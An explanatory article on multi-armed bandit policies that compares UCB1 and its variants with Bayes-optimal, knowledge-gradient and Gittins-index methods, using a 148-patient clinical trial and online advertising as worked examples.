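# Optimal learning versus upper-confidence-bound policies when each test is expensive

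## What is the problem, and why does the price of a test matter?

Optimal learning is the study of how to choose among uncertain options when you learn how good they are by trying them. It belongs to statistics and operations research, and it studies what probabilists and computer scientists call the multi-armed bandit problem. A website operator faces this kind of problem when choosing which of several advertisements to show each of the next few million visitors. So does a hospital with two treatments for a disease and 148 patients who arrive one at a time. Both must decide how long to keep trying an option that looks worse so far, because its poor results may be due only to bad luck.

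Villar and Jacko, in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials*, give numbers for the hospital's case. The standard treatment works for 30% of patients and the new one for 50%, but the doctors know neither figure. The trial has 148 patients because, in a conventional design with half the patients on each treatment, that is enough to give at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power.

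The same terms apply in both cases. Each option is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A policy is a rule for choosing which arm to try next, given everything observed so far. Two examples are "alternate between the treatments" and "stay with a treatment until it fails, then switch". *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020) compares a policy to a laboratory protocol. The horizon is the total number of tests, or of patients, over which results count. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) matches the terms that different fields use. A biostatistician's patients correspond to a marketer's impressions (single showings of an advertisement), and the treatments correspond to advertisements.

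Any policy has to divide its tests between exploiting, which means using the arm that looks best now, and exploring, which means trying another arm because it might be better. In *Optimal Learning*, Powell and Frazier (2008) give the example of someone starting a job in Manhattan with rough estimates of the travel time for five routes to work. One route is estimated to take 22 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4, and another 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 12. If the errors are normally distributed, the 30-minute route has about a 10% chance of really taking less than 15 minutes, compared with 4% for the 22-minute route. Trying the 30-minute route once will probably waste some time, but if it turns out to be faster, the commuter can save time on every later working day. On the last day of the job, the commuter should take the 22-minute route because there are no later trips on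 which to use what a test reveals.

### Beliefs

Each of the commuter's estimates, with its margin of error, is an example of a belief, which is a probability distribution over how good an arm is. A belief is called the prior before any data is seen and the posterior afterward. When each outcome is a success or a failure, the convenient distribution is the Beta, whose two parameters Villar and Jacko interpret as counts of imaginary successes and failures before the first patient. Under Beta(1,1), every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

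Updating is then a matter of counting. A success adds one to the first parameter and a failure adds one to the second, so Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(2,1) after one success. The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a+b), and the estimated success rate has gone from 1/2 to 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same answer the long way round. It multiplies the prior density, which is 1 everywhere, by the probability of what happened, which is θ if the true success rate is θ. The result is proportional to θ. Scaling it so that the area under it equals 1 gives 2θ, and the mean of that density is

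∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3.

This mean is also the probability that the next patient on the treatment will do well, as far as the hospital can tell.

The jump is large for one patient because Beta(1,1) contains so little information. Suppose the standard treatment already has 30 successes and 70 failures on record. Starting from Beta(1,1), the belief about it is now Beta(31,71), with a mean of 0.304, and another success would raise the mean only to 0.311. One patient can therefore shift the belief about a new treatment much more than the belief about an old one, a difference that a policy based only on averages ignores.

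The prior also brings in outside knowledge. Reyes and Powell describe their field as "little data", in which a laboratory has to choose its first experiment without any results, but its scientists know a good deal of chemistry and can express it in a prior. A bad prior does more harm when data are few. Data from a million visitors will correct almost any mistaken starting belief about an advertisement, but ten patients may be too few to correct one about a treatment.

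### Two measures of loss

Cumulative regret is the total reward a policy is expected to lose, over all tests, by not always using the best arm. If the hospital knew which treatment was better, it would give that treatment to all 148 patients and expect 74 successes. An equal split has an expected 37 successes on the better treatment and 22.2 on the other, for a total of 59.2. Its cumulative regret is the difference, 14.8 successes.

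Final regret, which most of the literature calls simple regret, is how much worse the arm chosen at the end is than the best arm. The equal split does very well on this measure. With 74 patients on each treatment, the worse one finishes ahead only about one time in 200. Choosing it would mean 0.2 fewer successes per later patient, so the final regret averages about 0.001, or one lost success for every thousand people who later get the chosen treatment.

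It is easy to improve one measure by making the other worse. Suppose that, by luck, the hospital had given 138 patients the better treatment and only 10 the worse. It would lose two successes during the trial. But ten patients are too few to judge a treatment reliably, so the worse treatment would finish ahead about one time in ten, losing on average about twenty successes per thousand later patients. In total, the lopsided split loses fewer successes if a hundred patients follow the trial (about 4 against 15) and more if a thousand do (about 22 against 16).

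The choice of horizon therefore matters a great deal. Villar and Jacko note that the bandit literature usually sets it equal to the size of the trial, but that in medicine it may make more sense to count the whole patient population, including those who receive the chosen treatment later. The longer horizon favours more exploration, because more people can benefit from the early patients' results.

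The choice of measure depends on where the learning happens. When a business or a doctor learns in the field, every outcome counts, because the tests are also the real operation. A chemist learning in a test phase can fail without hurting anyone, so only the final choice matters. Powell and Frazier call these online and offline learning, though "online" here doesn't refer to the internet. On a later web page, also titled *Optimal Learning*, Powell writes the objective in the field as the sum of all observed outcomes and the objective of a test phase as the performance of the arm chosen at the end. He adds that exploration is still difficult in the laboratory, because budgets run out. A clinical trial falls between the two, since its purpose is the final choice but its test subjects are patients.

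### The price of a patient and the price of an impression

Villar and Jacko write that in digital marketing, firms can try things out on "millions of users at negligible cost". An advertiser who pays $2 per thousand impressions, for example, spends about 30 cents on 148 of them and starts to get clicks almost at once.

Clinical trials are small by comparison. *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023* (Sullenger, Clare and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,673 trials that started in 2023 and had at least one American site. Actual or planned enrolment was 100 people or fewer in 63.5% of them, and more than a thousand in only about one in 23. The trials that support a new drug's approval tend to be only a little larger. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024* (Sanchez, Wright and Agboola, 2026) found a median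 of 193 participants per drug across 54 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved that year. For cancer drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, *Pivotal studies of pharmacotherapies approved by the US FDA for cancer treatment* (Chow, Im and colleagues, 2026) reports a median planned size of 147.5 patients, so the imaginary hospital with its 148 is an ordinary case.

Results also come slowly. In the main trials behind drugs approved from 2015 to 2017, the median time to the primary outcome, or the median follow-up where the outcome was an event such as a relapse, was 24 weeks (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020, *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*). A hospital that waited that long for each result before treating the next patient would need 68 years to get through 148 patients, so doctors have to treat many patients before the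 first outcomes are in. The standard mathematical model, including Villar and Jacko's, assumes that each outcome arrives before the next decision, which is close to true for a website but not for a drug trial.

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates that drug companies spend an average of $6,475 on research and development for each additional month that one patient spends in a trial. At that rate, a 24-week trial would cost roughly $36,000 per patient, or a little over $5 million for 148 patients. This rate is high for the trial alone because it includes laboratory work and overheads. But Villar and Jacko cite costs of more than $100,000 per patient for some diseases, and at $100,000 per patient the same trial would cost nearly $15 million.

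A high price affects the choice of policy mostly by keeping the number of tests small, which makes the prior more important and leaves less time to recover from early mistakes. If the hospital is going to treat exactly 148 patients, and each costs the same whichever treatment they get, doubling the cost per patient doesn't change the ranking of policies. The price does matter directly if the hospital can stop early and save the money, because the objective should then include the cost of a test.

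An expensive test also justifies more computation in choosing it. Powell and Frazier remark that it is worth going to some trouble before drilling a $10 million hole in search of oil, but hardly any before the next step of a search algorithm on a computer. Time matters too, since a website has to choose an advertisement while the page loads, whereas a hospital can let a computer run overnight if that leads to a better choice of treatment for the next patient.

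### The claim about UCB policies

Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, first stated the problem in 1933 with expensive tests in mind. Jacko quotes him as saying it was important in cases where data accumulate slowly, where "the individuals treated are valuable", or both. The word "bandit" came into the literature only in the 1950s.

Much of the later theory, however, concerns long runs of tests. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) policy tries the arm with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for uncertainty. It is attractive because theorists have proved limits on how often it will pick a wrong arm. Optimal learning policies instead estimate how much each possible test should add to the objective, given the prior and the number of tests left. Powell and his colleagues developed one such policy, the knowledge gradient, which picks the test whose single result has the highest expected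 value of information, meaning the expected improvement in a later decision.

Reyes and Powell write that UCB policies are "simply not well suited to the setting of expensive experiments", and associate these policies with finding the advertisement that draws the most clicks. Powell repeats the judgement on his web page. He reasons that when experiments are expensive, the experimenter has to rely on prior knowledge, which the knowledge gradient uses, and has plenty of time for the knowledge gradient's heavier calculations.

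This claim comes from the inventors of a rival method and should be tested. A result on Powell's own web page is evidence against it. He compared the knowledge gradient with interval estimation, which is closely related to the classic UCB policy and has one adjustable parameter. Interval estimation won when that parameter was set to its best value. Powell replies that finding the best value took 10,000 simulations for each candidate setting, which he considers infeasible in practice, and that the knowledge gradient should do much better on very small budgets. Both points are plausible and can be checked.

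The claim also covers very different situations. One of Reyes and Powell's examples is the search for a cancer drug among 100,000 or more molecular combinations, with enough money to test 40 or 50 of them. A textbook UCB policy begins by trying every arm once, so it would exhaust the budget before using any of the results. In the hospital, trying every arm once takes only two of the 148 patients, so if UCB policies do badly there, it must be for some other reason.

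Both cumulative and final regret matter in medicine. Doctors running a trial assign patients to treatments as the patients arrive, and the relevant measure for those patients is cumulative regret. Afterwards someone has to decide which treatment to adopt, perhaps for far more people than the trial enrolled, and then even a small final regret per person adds up.

The remaining decision is how to treat one patient. Reyes and Powell give the example of diabetes, where about 30% of patients respond poorly to metformin, the most popular drug for controlling blood sugar. The alternatives are about two dozen drugs in four main groups, and their benefits and side effects differ from person to person. The horizon is the number of drugs that one person can reasonably try. The arms are related, since a patient's response to one drug is evidence about how they would respond to others in its group.

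## How do upper-confidence-bound policies work, and what do their guarantees say about a small trial?

UCB policies grew out of work on very long runs of tests. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) sought to maximize total reward as the number of tests goes to infinity. They considered clinical trials a worthier application than slot machines, but they described trials with "a long sequence of patients". Their policy used an upper confidence bound for each arm, a value that the arm's true average is unlikely to exceed.

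The best-known policy of this kind is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). It is easier to compute than Lai and Robbins's policy. Its guarantee also holds after any number of tests, while theirs holds only as the number of tests approaches infinity, so UCB1 is a reasonable candidate for the hospital with 148 patients.

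### The UCB1 rule

UCB1 works with any outcomes between 0 and 1. In the hospital, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The rule has three steps:

1. Try every arm once.
2. Give each arm an index, equal to its average outcome so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n). Here t is the number of tests so far on all arms together, and n is the number on this arm.
3. Try the arm with the highest index, record the outcome, and go back to step 2.

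Testing an arm increases its n and shrinks its bonus, which halves each time n quadruples. Testing other arms increases only t, so the arm's bonus slowly grows.

Suppose the new treatment works for the first patient who gets it, and the standard treatment fails for the first patient who gets it. The next few choices might go like this:

| Patients so far | New treatment | Index | Standard treatment | Index | Next patient gets |
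|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 success in 1 | 2.18 | 0 successes in 1 | 1.18 | New |
| 3 | 1 success in 2 | 1.55 | 0 successes in 1 | 1.48 | New |
| 4 | 2 successes in 3 | 1.63 | 0 successes in 1 | 1.67 | Standard |

The policy gives the fifth patient a treatment that failed in its only test, because one failure is weak evidence. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The policy acts as if each arm were as good as the data plausibly allow. If the arm is that good, the patient benefits. Otherwise, the result lowers the arm's index.

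Without a bonus, a policy can settle permanently on the worse treatment after bad luck at the start. Suppose the hospital tries each treatment once and then always uses the one with the higher average. There is a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that the new treatment fails on its first patient and the standard one succeeds. The new treatment's average then stays at zero while the standard one's stays above zero, so every later patient gets the worse treatment. This possibility alone reduces the expected number of successes by 0.03 per patient, or about 4 in a trial of 148 patients and 30,000 among a million.

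### Where the bonus comes from

The size of the bonus comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its true value. Take n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, with true mean μ. For any margin c,

P(average ≤ μ − c) ≤ e^(−2nc²),

and the same limit applies to averages that are too high by c or more. Auer and colleagues chose the margin that makes the right-hand side equal to 1/t⁴. This requires 2nc² = 4 ln t, and therefore c = √(2 ln t / n), which is the bonus.

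For a given number of tests on an arm, the chance that its true success rate is at or above its index is therefore at most 1/t⁴, which is one in 810,000 after 30 patients. Medical statisticians usually accept much more risk. If ten of those 30 patients received a treatment, an ordinary upper confidence limit that fails 2.5% of the time adds about 0.3 to the treatment's average, while UCB1 adds 0.82.

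### The guarantee and its proof

Write Δ for the gap between the best arm's true average and that of some worse arm. Theorem 1 of Auer and colleagues states that after any number N of tests, UCB1's cumulative regret is at most

8 × (sum of ln N / Δ over the worse arms) + (1 + π²/3) × (sum of the gaps Δ).

The proof limits how often UCB1 tries a worse arm. Whenever it does so after the opening round, at least one of these must be true:

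- The best arm has been unlucky, and its average is below its true value by at least its bonus.
- The worse arm has been lucky, and its average is above its true value by at least its bonus.
- The worse arm has had few tests, and twice its bonus is still larger than Δ.

To see why, suppose none of them holds. Then the best arm's index is above its true value. The worse arm's average is less than one bonus above its own true value, so its index is less than two bonuses above that value. Two bonuses add up to at most Δ, so the worse arm's index is below the best arm's true value, and UCB1 will not choose the worse arm.

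A worse arm has had enough tests once n reaches 8 ln N / Δ², because twice the bonus is then at most Δ. After that, it is tested again only if there is bad luck with the best arm or good luck with the worse one. Each kind of luck has a probability of at most 1/t⁴ for given numbers of tests on the two arms. But those numbers also depend on luck, so the proof adds up the probabilities for every possible pair, of which there are at most t². The total is at most 2/t² at time t, and summing over all t gives π²/3. This is why the proof requires a probability as small as 1/t⁴.

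UCB1 tries a worse arm at most 8 ln N / Δ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average, where the 1 allows for rounding up. Each of these tests loses Δ, so multiplying the bound by Δ gives the theorem.

### Logarithmic regret and the Lai-Robbins bound

Theorists call this logarithmic regret. Increasing the number of tests from a thousand to a million only doubles ln N, but it multiplies the total loss of the policy without a bonus by a thousand. The average loss per test under UCB1 therefore falls towards zero.

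Lai and Robbins had already proved that no policy can do fundamentally better in the long run. Their bound applies to any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of N, whatever the arms' true averages. This condition excludes policies such as "always give the new treatment", which does perfectly if the new treatment happens to be better. For success-or-failure outcomes, a policy that meets the condition must eventually try each worse arm at least

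ln N / kl(p, q)

times, where p is the worse arm's success rate and q is the best arm's. The quantity kl(p, q), called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity kl(p, q) measures how much evidence an average outcome provides that the success rate is p rather than q. For the hospital, kl(0.3, 0.5) is 0.082.

The argument compares the real hospital with an imaginary one where the standard treatment works for slightly more than 50% of patients and is therefore the better choice. A policy that hardly ever tries the standard treatment collects too little data to distinguish the two hospitals, so in the imaginary one it would risk giving almost everyone the worse treatment. Making that risk small enough requires evidence of about N to 1 against the imaginary hospital. Each patient on the standard treatment adds an average of 0.082 to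 the natural logarithm of those odds, so the policy needs about 12.2 ln N such patients.

For 148 patients, the Lai-Robbins formula gives 61 patients on the standard treatment and 12 lost successes. But the formula describes only the limit of very long runs, and a policy can lose less in a real trial. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) reports simulations of Thompson sampling, a policy that chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. With six arms whose success rates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, the policy's regret stayed below the Lai-Robbins figure unless the run was extremely long.

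They also proved that regret grows almost in proportion to the number of tests at first, while there is too little data to tell the arms apart. Regret grows logarithmically only in a final phase, which they say may often be unreachable in practice. The length of the opening phase depends on the arms. For the hospital's two treatments, their simplest short-run bound gives no information beyond six patients, so it can't be used to predict regret in a trial of 148 either.

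### What the guarantee is worth at 148 patients

The hospital has one worse arm, with a gap of 0.2, so Theorem 1 limits its expected loss to 40 ln N + 0.9 successes. The table compares this limit with the losses from two policies that learn nothing during the trial.

| Patients | UCB1's guaranteed limit | Everyone gets the worse treatment | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 201 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
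| 1,460 | 292 | 292 | 146 |
| 3,240 | 324 | 648 | 324 |
| 10,000 | 369 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 553 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

UCB1's guarantee is useless for a trial of 148 patients, because it allows a loss of 201 successes when giving everyone the worse treatment would lose only 29.6. It is based on a limit on how many patients receive the worse treatment, and here that limit is about 1,004, nearly seven times the size of the trial. The guaranteed limit on losses drops below the loss from giving everyone the worse treatment at about 1,460 patients, and below the loss from an equal split between the treatments at about 3,240. For the guarantee to beat the worst possible result with only 148 patients, the success rates would have to differ by at least 0.53, as with rates of 30% and 83%.

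*Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023) notes that results about the limit, as the number of tests grows without bound, can predict practical performance poorly, and that researchers now expect guarantees for a finite number of tests. Theorem 1 is such a guarantee, but in the hospital's case it is no more informative than a result about the limit.

A later analysis described by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi tightens the main term of UCB1's regret bound from 8 ln N / Δ to 2 ln N / Δ, which reduces 200 lost successes to 50. They also report that regret stays logarithmic if the UCB coefficient, which is the 2 inside the square root, is replaced by any number above 0.5. With a coefficient just above 0.5, the main term falls to 12.5 lost successes, close to the Lai-Robbins figure. But the bounds also include lower-order terms, which may not be small compared with 12.5.

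None of this shows that UCB1 would do badly in the hospital, because a loose bound on a loss is compatible with a small loss. A rough calculation shows how loose this one is. Suppose luck played no part, and each treatment's average always equalled its true success rate. UCB1 would keep the two indices roughly level, so by the end of the trial

0.5 + √(2 ln 148 / n_new) ≈ 0.3 + √(2 ln 148 / n_standard).

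With 148 patients, the solution is about 109 on the new treatment and 39 on the standard one. The loss is about 8 successes, which is far below the guaranteed limit and about half the loss from an equal split. The loss in a real trial would vary by chance. The case against UCB1 has to rest on how it chooses treatments and on measured losses.

### How UCB1 uses up patients

The bonus is very large when there are few patients. Suppose that after 30 patients, 20 have had the new treatment and 10 the standard one. The bonuses are 0.58 and 0.82 (or 0.59 and 0.83 if t includes the next patient). The next patient therefore gets the standard treatment even if its success rate so far is 0.2 lower. For example, if the new treatment has worked for 50% of its patients and the standard one for 30%, the indices are 1.08 and 1.12. Both exceed 1, the highest possible success rate.

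More data doesn't fix this. In the long run the new treatment's bonus almost vanishes, and UCB1 returns to the standard treatment whenever that treatment's bonus, √(2 ln t / n), exceeds the gap of 0.2. It therefore gives the standard treatment to about 50 ln N patients, roughly four times the Lai-Robbins minimum, because it uses a coefficient of 2 where the tighter proofs require only 0.5.

The index also doesn't depend on how many patients remain. Suppose 147 patients have been treated and one remains, with 54 successes in 108 on the new treatment and 12 in 39 on the standard one. The indices are 0.804 and 0.814, so UCB1 gives the last patient the standard treatment. With Beta(1,1) priors, the standard treatment has only about a 2% chance of being better. Choosing it lowers the patient's expected chance of success by about 18 percentage points, and no later patient in the trial can use the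 information gained. In the luck-free calculation, about two of the last ten patients get the standard treatment.

Exploring so late could make sense if many people will later receive the winning treatment, but UCB1 would explore just as late if nobody would receive it. Jacko traces this to the tradition that Lai and Robbins began, which prioritizes eventually identifying the better arm, given unlimited time, over limiting losses along the way, while other schools weigh learning against reward according to the horizon.

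UCB1 also does not use prior knowledge. If the standard treatment has 30 successes and 70 failures on record, the hospital knows its success rate to within about nine percentage points. UCB1 still gives it the same initial bonus as an untried treatment. The hospital could count the old patients as part of the trial, but the formula cannot include vaguer knowledge, such as a chemist's opinion that one compound should work better than another.

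An arm's index depends only on its own results and the total number of tests. If two drugs are chemically similar, a success with one doesn't raise the other's index, whereas a policy that uses correlated beliefs can update its estimates of both from one test. Every arm therefore needs its own patients, starting with one each. This matters little with two treatments but more with twenty. If one of the twenty works for 50% of patients and the others for 30%, UCB1 gives the best treatment only 10 or 11 of the 148 patients in the luck-free calculation, compared with seven under an equal split.

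### Why the same features suit advertising

If 2% of viewers click on one advertisement and 1% click on another, the gap is only 0.01, so the guarantee takes much longer to become informative. The policy needs about 1.1 million impressions before its guaranteed result is better than always showing the worse advertisement. But at $2 per thousand, those impressions cost about $2,200.

In the luck-free calculation, UCB1 shows the worse advertisement about 231,000 times over ten million impressions. That loses about 2,300 clicks out of a possible 200,000, or just over 1%. In the hospital, the same calculation gives a loss of 8 successes out of 74, or 11%.

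The opening round is also cheap, since showing each of ten advertisements once costs two cents. Each advertisement soon has thousands of results of its own, so the advertiser gains less from prior knowledge and from using one advertisement's results to judge a similar one.

Ignoring the horizon can be an advantage for an advertiser who doesn't know when a campaign will end, because Theorem 1 holds whenever it stops. *A Contextual-bandit-based Approach for Informed Decision-making in Clinical Trials* (2018) explains that the upper bound of a neglected treatment keeps growing until the policy tries it again. These retests help keep the policy from abandoning the best option after a bad start, but they use a much larger share of a 148-patient trial than of an advertising campaign that reaches millions.

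Theorem 1 limits the average loss over many hypothetical runs, but a single run can lose much more. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the probability of a loss proportional to the length of the run falls only as a power of that length, and that policies that don't use the horizon essentially cannot avoid this. An advertiser running many campaigns can offset bad results with good ones more easily than a hospital running one trial.

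UCB1 is also popular online because it is fast. It stores only two numbers for each advertisement, the impressions and the clicks, and computes each index with one logarithm and one square root, so it can easily choose an advertisement while a page loads. But real advertising differs from the standard model. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the set of available advertisements may change over time, and that each one may be limited in how often it can appear.

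### Variants with smaller bonuses

Several related policies explore less than UCB1, including UCB1-tuned, which Auer and colleagues also proposed. It replaces the coefficient of 2 with an upper estimate of the variance of the arm's outcomes, capped at 1/4, the largest variance that a success-or-failure outcome can have. Its bonus is therefore at most about 35% of UCB1's. In their experiments, which ran for 100,000 tests, it did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every case. But they could not prove a regret bound for it, and a coefficient of 1/4 is below the range that the proofs for ordinary UCB policies cover.

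Another variant, kl-UCB, replaces the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound with a tighter one suited to the type of outcome. An arm's index is the largest success rate q for which n × kl(average, q) is at most ln t. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, Kaufmann (2016) adds a slower-growing term to ln t, which the proofs need. The index cannot exceed 1, and the policy's regret matches the Lai-Robbins bound in the long run.

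kl-UCB improves most on UCB1 when success rates are near 0 or 1, because outcomes then vary much less than the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound allows for. With click rates of 1% and 2%, kl-UCB shows the worse advertisement about 320 ln N times in the long run, while UCB1 shows it about 20,000 ln N times. So although UCB1 is practical for advertising, it isn't especially efficient there.

Interval estimation adds to each arm's estimate a fixed multiple of that estimate's standard deviation. Powell compared it with the knowledge gradient on his web page *Optimal Learning*. He expects the best multiple to lie between 0 and 3, and in his comparison it was about 1.7. The policy can use a prior, because the estimate and its standard deviation can come from a belief. But its bonus has no ln t term, which would raise the bonus of a neglected arm until the policy tried it again, so an arm with a bad start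 may stay abandoned.

The table shows what each policy would do after 30 patients, if the new treatment had succeeded in 10 of 20 patients and the standard one in 3 of 10. The interval-estimation figures use Beta(1,1) priors and a multiple of 1.7, and the kl-UCB figures use ln t alone.

| Policy | Index, new treatment | Index, standard treatment | Next patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | Standard |
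| UCB1-tuned | 0.71 | 0.59 | New |
| kl-UCB | 0.77 | 0.70 | New |
| Interval estimation | 0.68 | 0.56 | New |

A UCB policy can also take the horizon (the total number of tests) into account, though this doesn't always reduce exploration. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version whose bonus is larger when the planned run is longer and doesn't shrink as the end approaches. The horizon enters the formula only because a longer run gives the confidence bounds more chances to fail.

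Other versions explore less towards the end. In *Optimally Confident UCB* (2015), Lattimore calls the standard policy "too conservative" and proposes a bonus that depends on the horizon divided by the number of tests so far. An arm's bonus then shrinks over time even if the policy doesn't test it. Kaufmann discusses approximations from Bayesian theory that replace ln t with the logarithm of the number of patients remaining divided by the number already on that arm. These approximations also reduce exploration as the trial nears its end, but they are accurate only when many patients remain.

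UCB policies that use a known horizon are almost as old as UCB policies themselves. In 1987, Lai proposed such policies in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* and reported that they also performed very well in simulations of moderate length. Reyes and Powell conclude that UCB policies don't suit expensive experiments. If they base this on the horizon, their conclusion is too broad, because UCB1 ignores the horizon but not every UCB policy does.

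## What would the best possible policy do, and can it be computed?

The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected number of successes for a given prior and number of patients. Unlike UCB1, it accounts for both prior knowledge and the number of patients left. An example with two patients is enough to show how it works.

Suppose doctors know that the standard treatment works for 55% of patients. Nobody has tried the new one, and their belief about its success rate is Beta(1,1), which has a mean of 50%. If they have only one patient to treat, the standard treatment is the better choice.

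Now suppose there are two patients. Giving both of them the standard treatment yields an expected 1.100 successes. If the first patient gets the new treatment instead, a success raises its estimated rate to 2/3, and the second patient should get it too. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, and the second patient should get the standard treatment. The expected number of successes is

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

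The new treatment is now the better first choice, although the beliefs about both treatments haven't changed. Starting with it lowers the first patient's chance of success by 0.050 but raises the second patient's by 0.058 on average, a net gain of 0.008 expected successes. With a third patient, the gain grows to 0.075, with 1.725 expected successes against 1.650.

### Bellman's equation

The same reasoning works for longer trials and for two uncertain treatments. Let the belief about the standard treatment be Beta(a,b) and the belief about the new one Beta(c,d), with m patients left. These five numbers are the state of the problem, meaning everything about the past that matters for later decisions, so the order of the successes and failures makes no difference.

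Write V(a, b, c, d, m) for the highest expected number of successes among the m remaining patients. If the next patient gets the standard treatment and the hospital chooses optimally afterwards, the expected number is

S = a/(a+b) × [1 + V(a+1, b, c, d, m−1)] + b/(a+b) × V(a, b+1, c, d, m−1).

If the next patient gets the new treatment, it is

N = c/(c+d) × [1 + V(a, b, c+1, d, m−1)] + d/(c+d) × V(a, b, c, d+1, m−1).

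V(a, b, c, d, m) is the larger of S and N, and it is zero when no patients are left. This is Bellman's equation. According to Jacko, Richard Bellman first applied it to this problem in 1956, for the case where one success rate is known.

Each value depends only on values with one fewer patient left to treat, so a computer can start at the end of the trial and work backwards. For the last patient, the best choice under any belief is the treatment with the higher mean. Those results give the best choice for the second-to-last patient, and so on back to the first. This method is called backward recursion, or dynamic programming.

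For example, take three patients and two untried treatments, both with Beta(1,1) priors. If the first patient's treatment succeeds, staying with it gives an expected 1.333 successes among the other two patients, and switching gives 1.167. If it fails, staying gives 0.833 and switching gives 1.000. The optimal policy therefore stays after a success and switches after a failure, for a total of

0.5 × (1 + 1.333) + 0.5 × 1.000 = 1.667.

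A policy that ignored the results would expect 1.5 successes, and one that somehow knew the better treatment from the start would expect 2.

In a trial of 148 patients with two uncertain treatments, about 21 million combinations of results can arise. A policy has to specify a treatment for nearly all of them, so the number of possible policies has more than six million digits. Backward recursion compares two numbers for each combination instead of comparing whole policies with one another.

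The method can also handle other objectives. Jacko proved that counting all the successes at the end of the trial leads to the same optimal policy as counting them when they happen. A hospital can replace that final count with a different score. Villar and Jacko suggest penalizing very unequal treatment groups, which make the final comparison less reliable, and allowing the trial to stop early.

### The Gittins index

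In the two-patient example, the new treatment was worth trying against a standard treatment with a 55% success rate. It would not be worth trying against one with a 60% rate. The hospital would be indifferent at the rate p for which

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × p = 2p,

which gives p = 5/9, or about 0.556. This is the new treatment's index with two patients left. With three patients left, the index is 0.591, because there is more time to benefit from a good result.

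An index of this kind gives the best possible policy when the success rate of one of the two treatments is known. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, attributes this result to Bradt, Johnson and Karlin in 1956. The hospital should use the uncertain treatment as long as its index is above the known rate, then switch to the known treatment for good. It has no reason to switch back, because it learns nothing from the known treatment's results and fewer and fewer patients remain to benefit from further tests.

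With several uncertain treatments, it isn't obvious that such an index should help, because the alternative to each treatment is itself uncertain. In 1974, Gittins and Jones proved that it does if the trial has no last patient and each success counts for slightly less than one a patient earlier. If the first patient's success counts as 1, the second patient's counts as d, the third's as d², and so on. The optimal policy is then to calculate an index for each treatment separately and use the treatment with the highest one. The Gittins index is the largest value, over all possible rules for when to stop using the treatment, of

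(expected discounted successes before stopping) / (expected discounted number of patients before stopping).

In the two-patient example without discounting, the best rule is to use the new treatment once, and a second time only if the first patient does well. This gives 0.833 expected successes from an expected 1.5 patients, so the ratio is again 5/9.

A common choice for d is 0.99, which is equivalent to a trial with a 1% chance of ending after each patient. The expected number of remaining patients stays the same however long the trial has run, so a treatment's index depends only on the belief about that treatment.

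Lattimore cites Weber's interpretation, which helps explain why the treatments can be considered separately. Imagine the hospital earns $1 for each success but pays a fee each time it uses a treatment. A treatment's index is the highest fee at which the hospital could expect to break even if it could stop using the treatment whenever it liked. Suppose each treatment's fee starts at its index. If bad results push the index below the fee, the fee drops to match it, but good results leave the fee unchanged.

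Under these fees, the hospital can't expect to make a profit with any policy, so its expected discounted successes can't exceed its expected discounted fees. Each treatment's fees never rise, and they depend only on that treatment's own results. Because of the discounting, the hospital pays the largest total by paying the highest fees first, which it does by always using the treatment with the highest index. It also breaks even under this policy, because it never leaves a treatment whose index is still above its fee. Its expected discounted successes therefore equal the largest expected total it could pay under any policy, so no other policy can do better.

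Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give formulas for the number of steps that backward recursion and the index each require. For three treatments and a calculation that looks 100 patients ahead, backward recursion takes about 1.1 billion steps, while the index takes on the order of 4,900. The index's step count doesn't depend on the number of treatments, so one table of indices works for any number of them, and the hospital can even add a treatment partway through the trial.

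A set of slides by Villar (2018), *From Multi-armed Bandit Problems to Response-Adaptive Randomisation*, follows the rule patient by patient, with d = 0.99 and Beta(1,1) priors:

| Patient | Index, standard | Index, new | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.870 | New (coin toss) | Success |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.910 | New | Failure |
| 3 | 0.870 | 0.784 | Standard | Success |
| 4 | 0.910 | 0.784 | Standard | Success |
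| 5 | 0.929 | 0.784 | Standard | Failure |
| 6 | 0.827 | 0.784 | Standard | |

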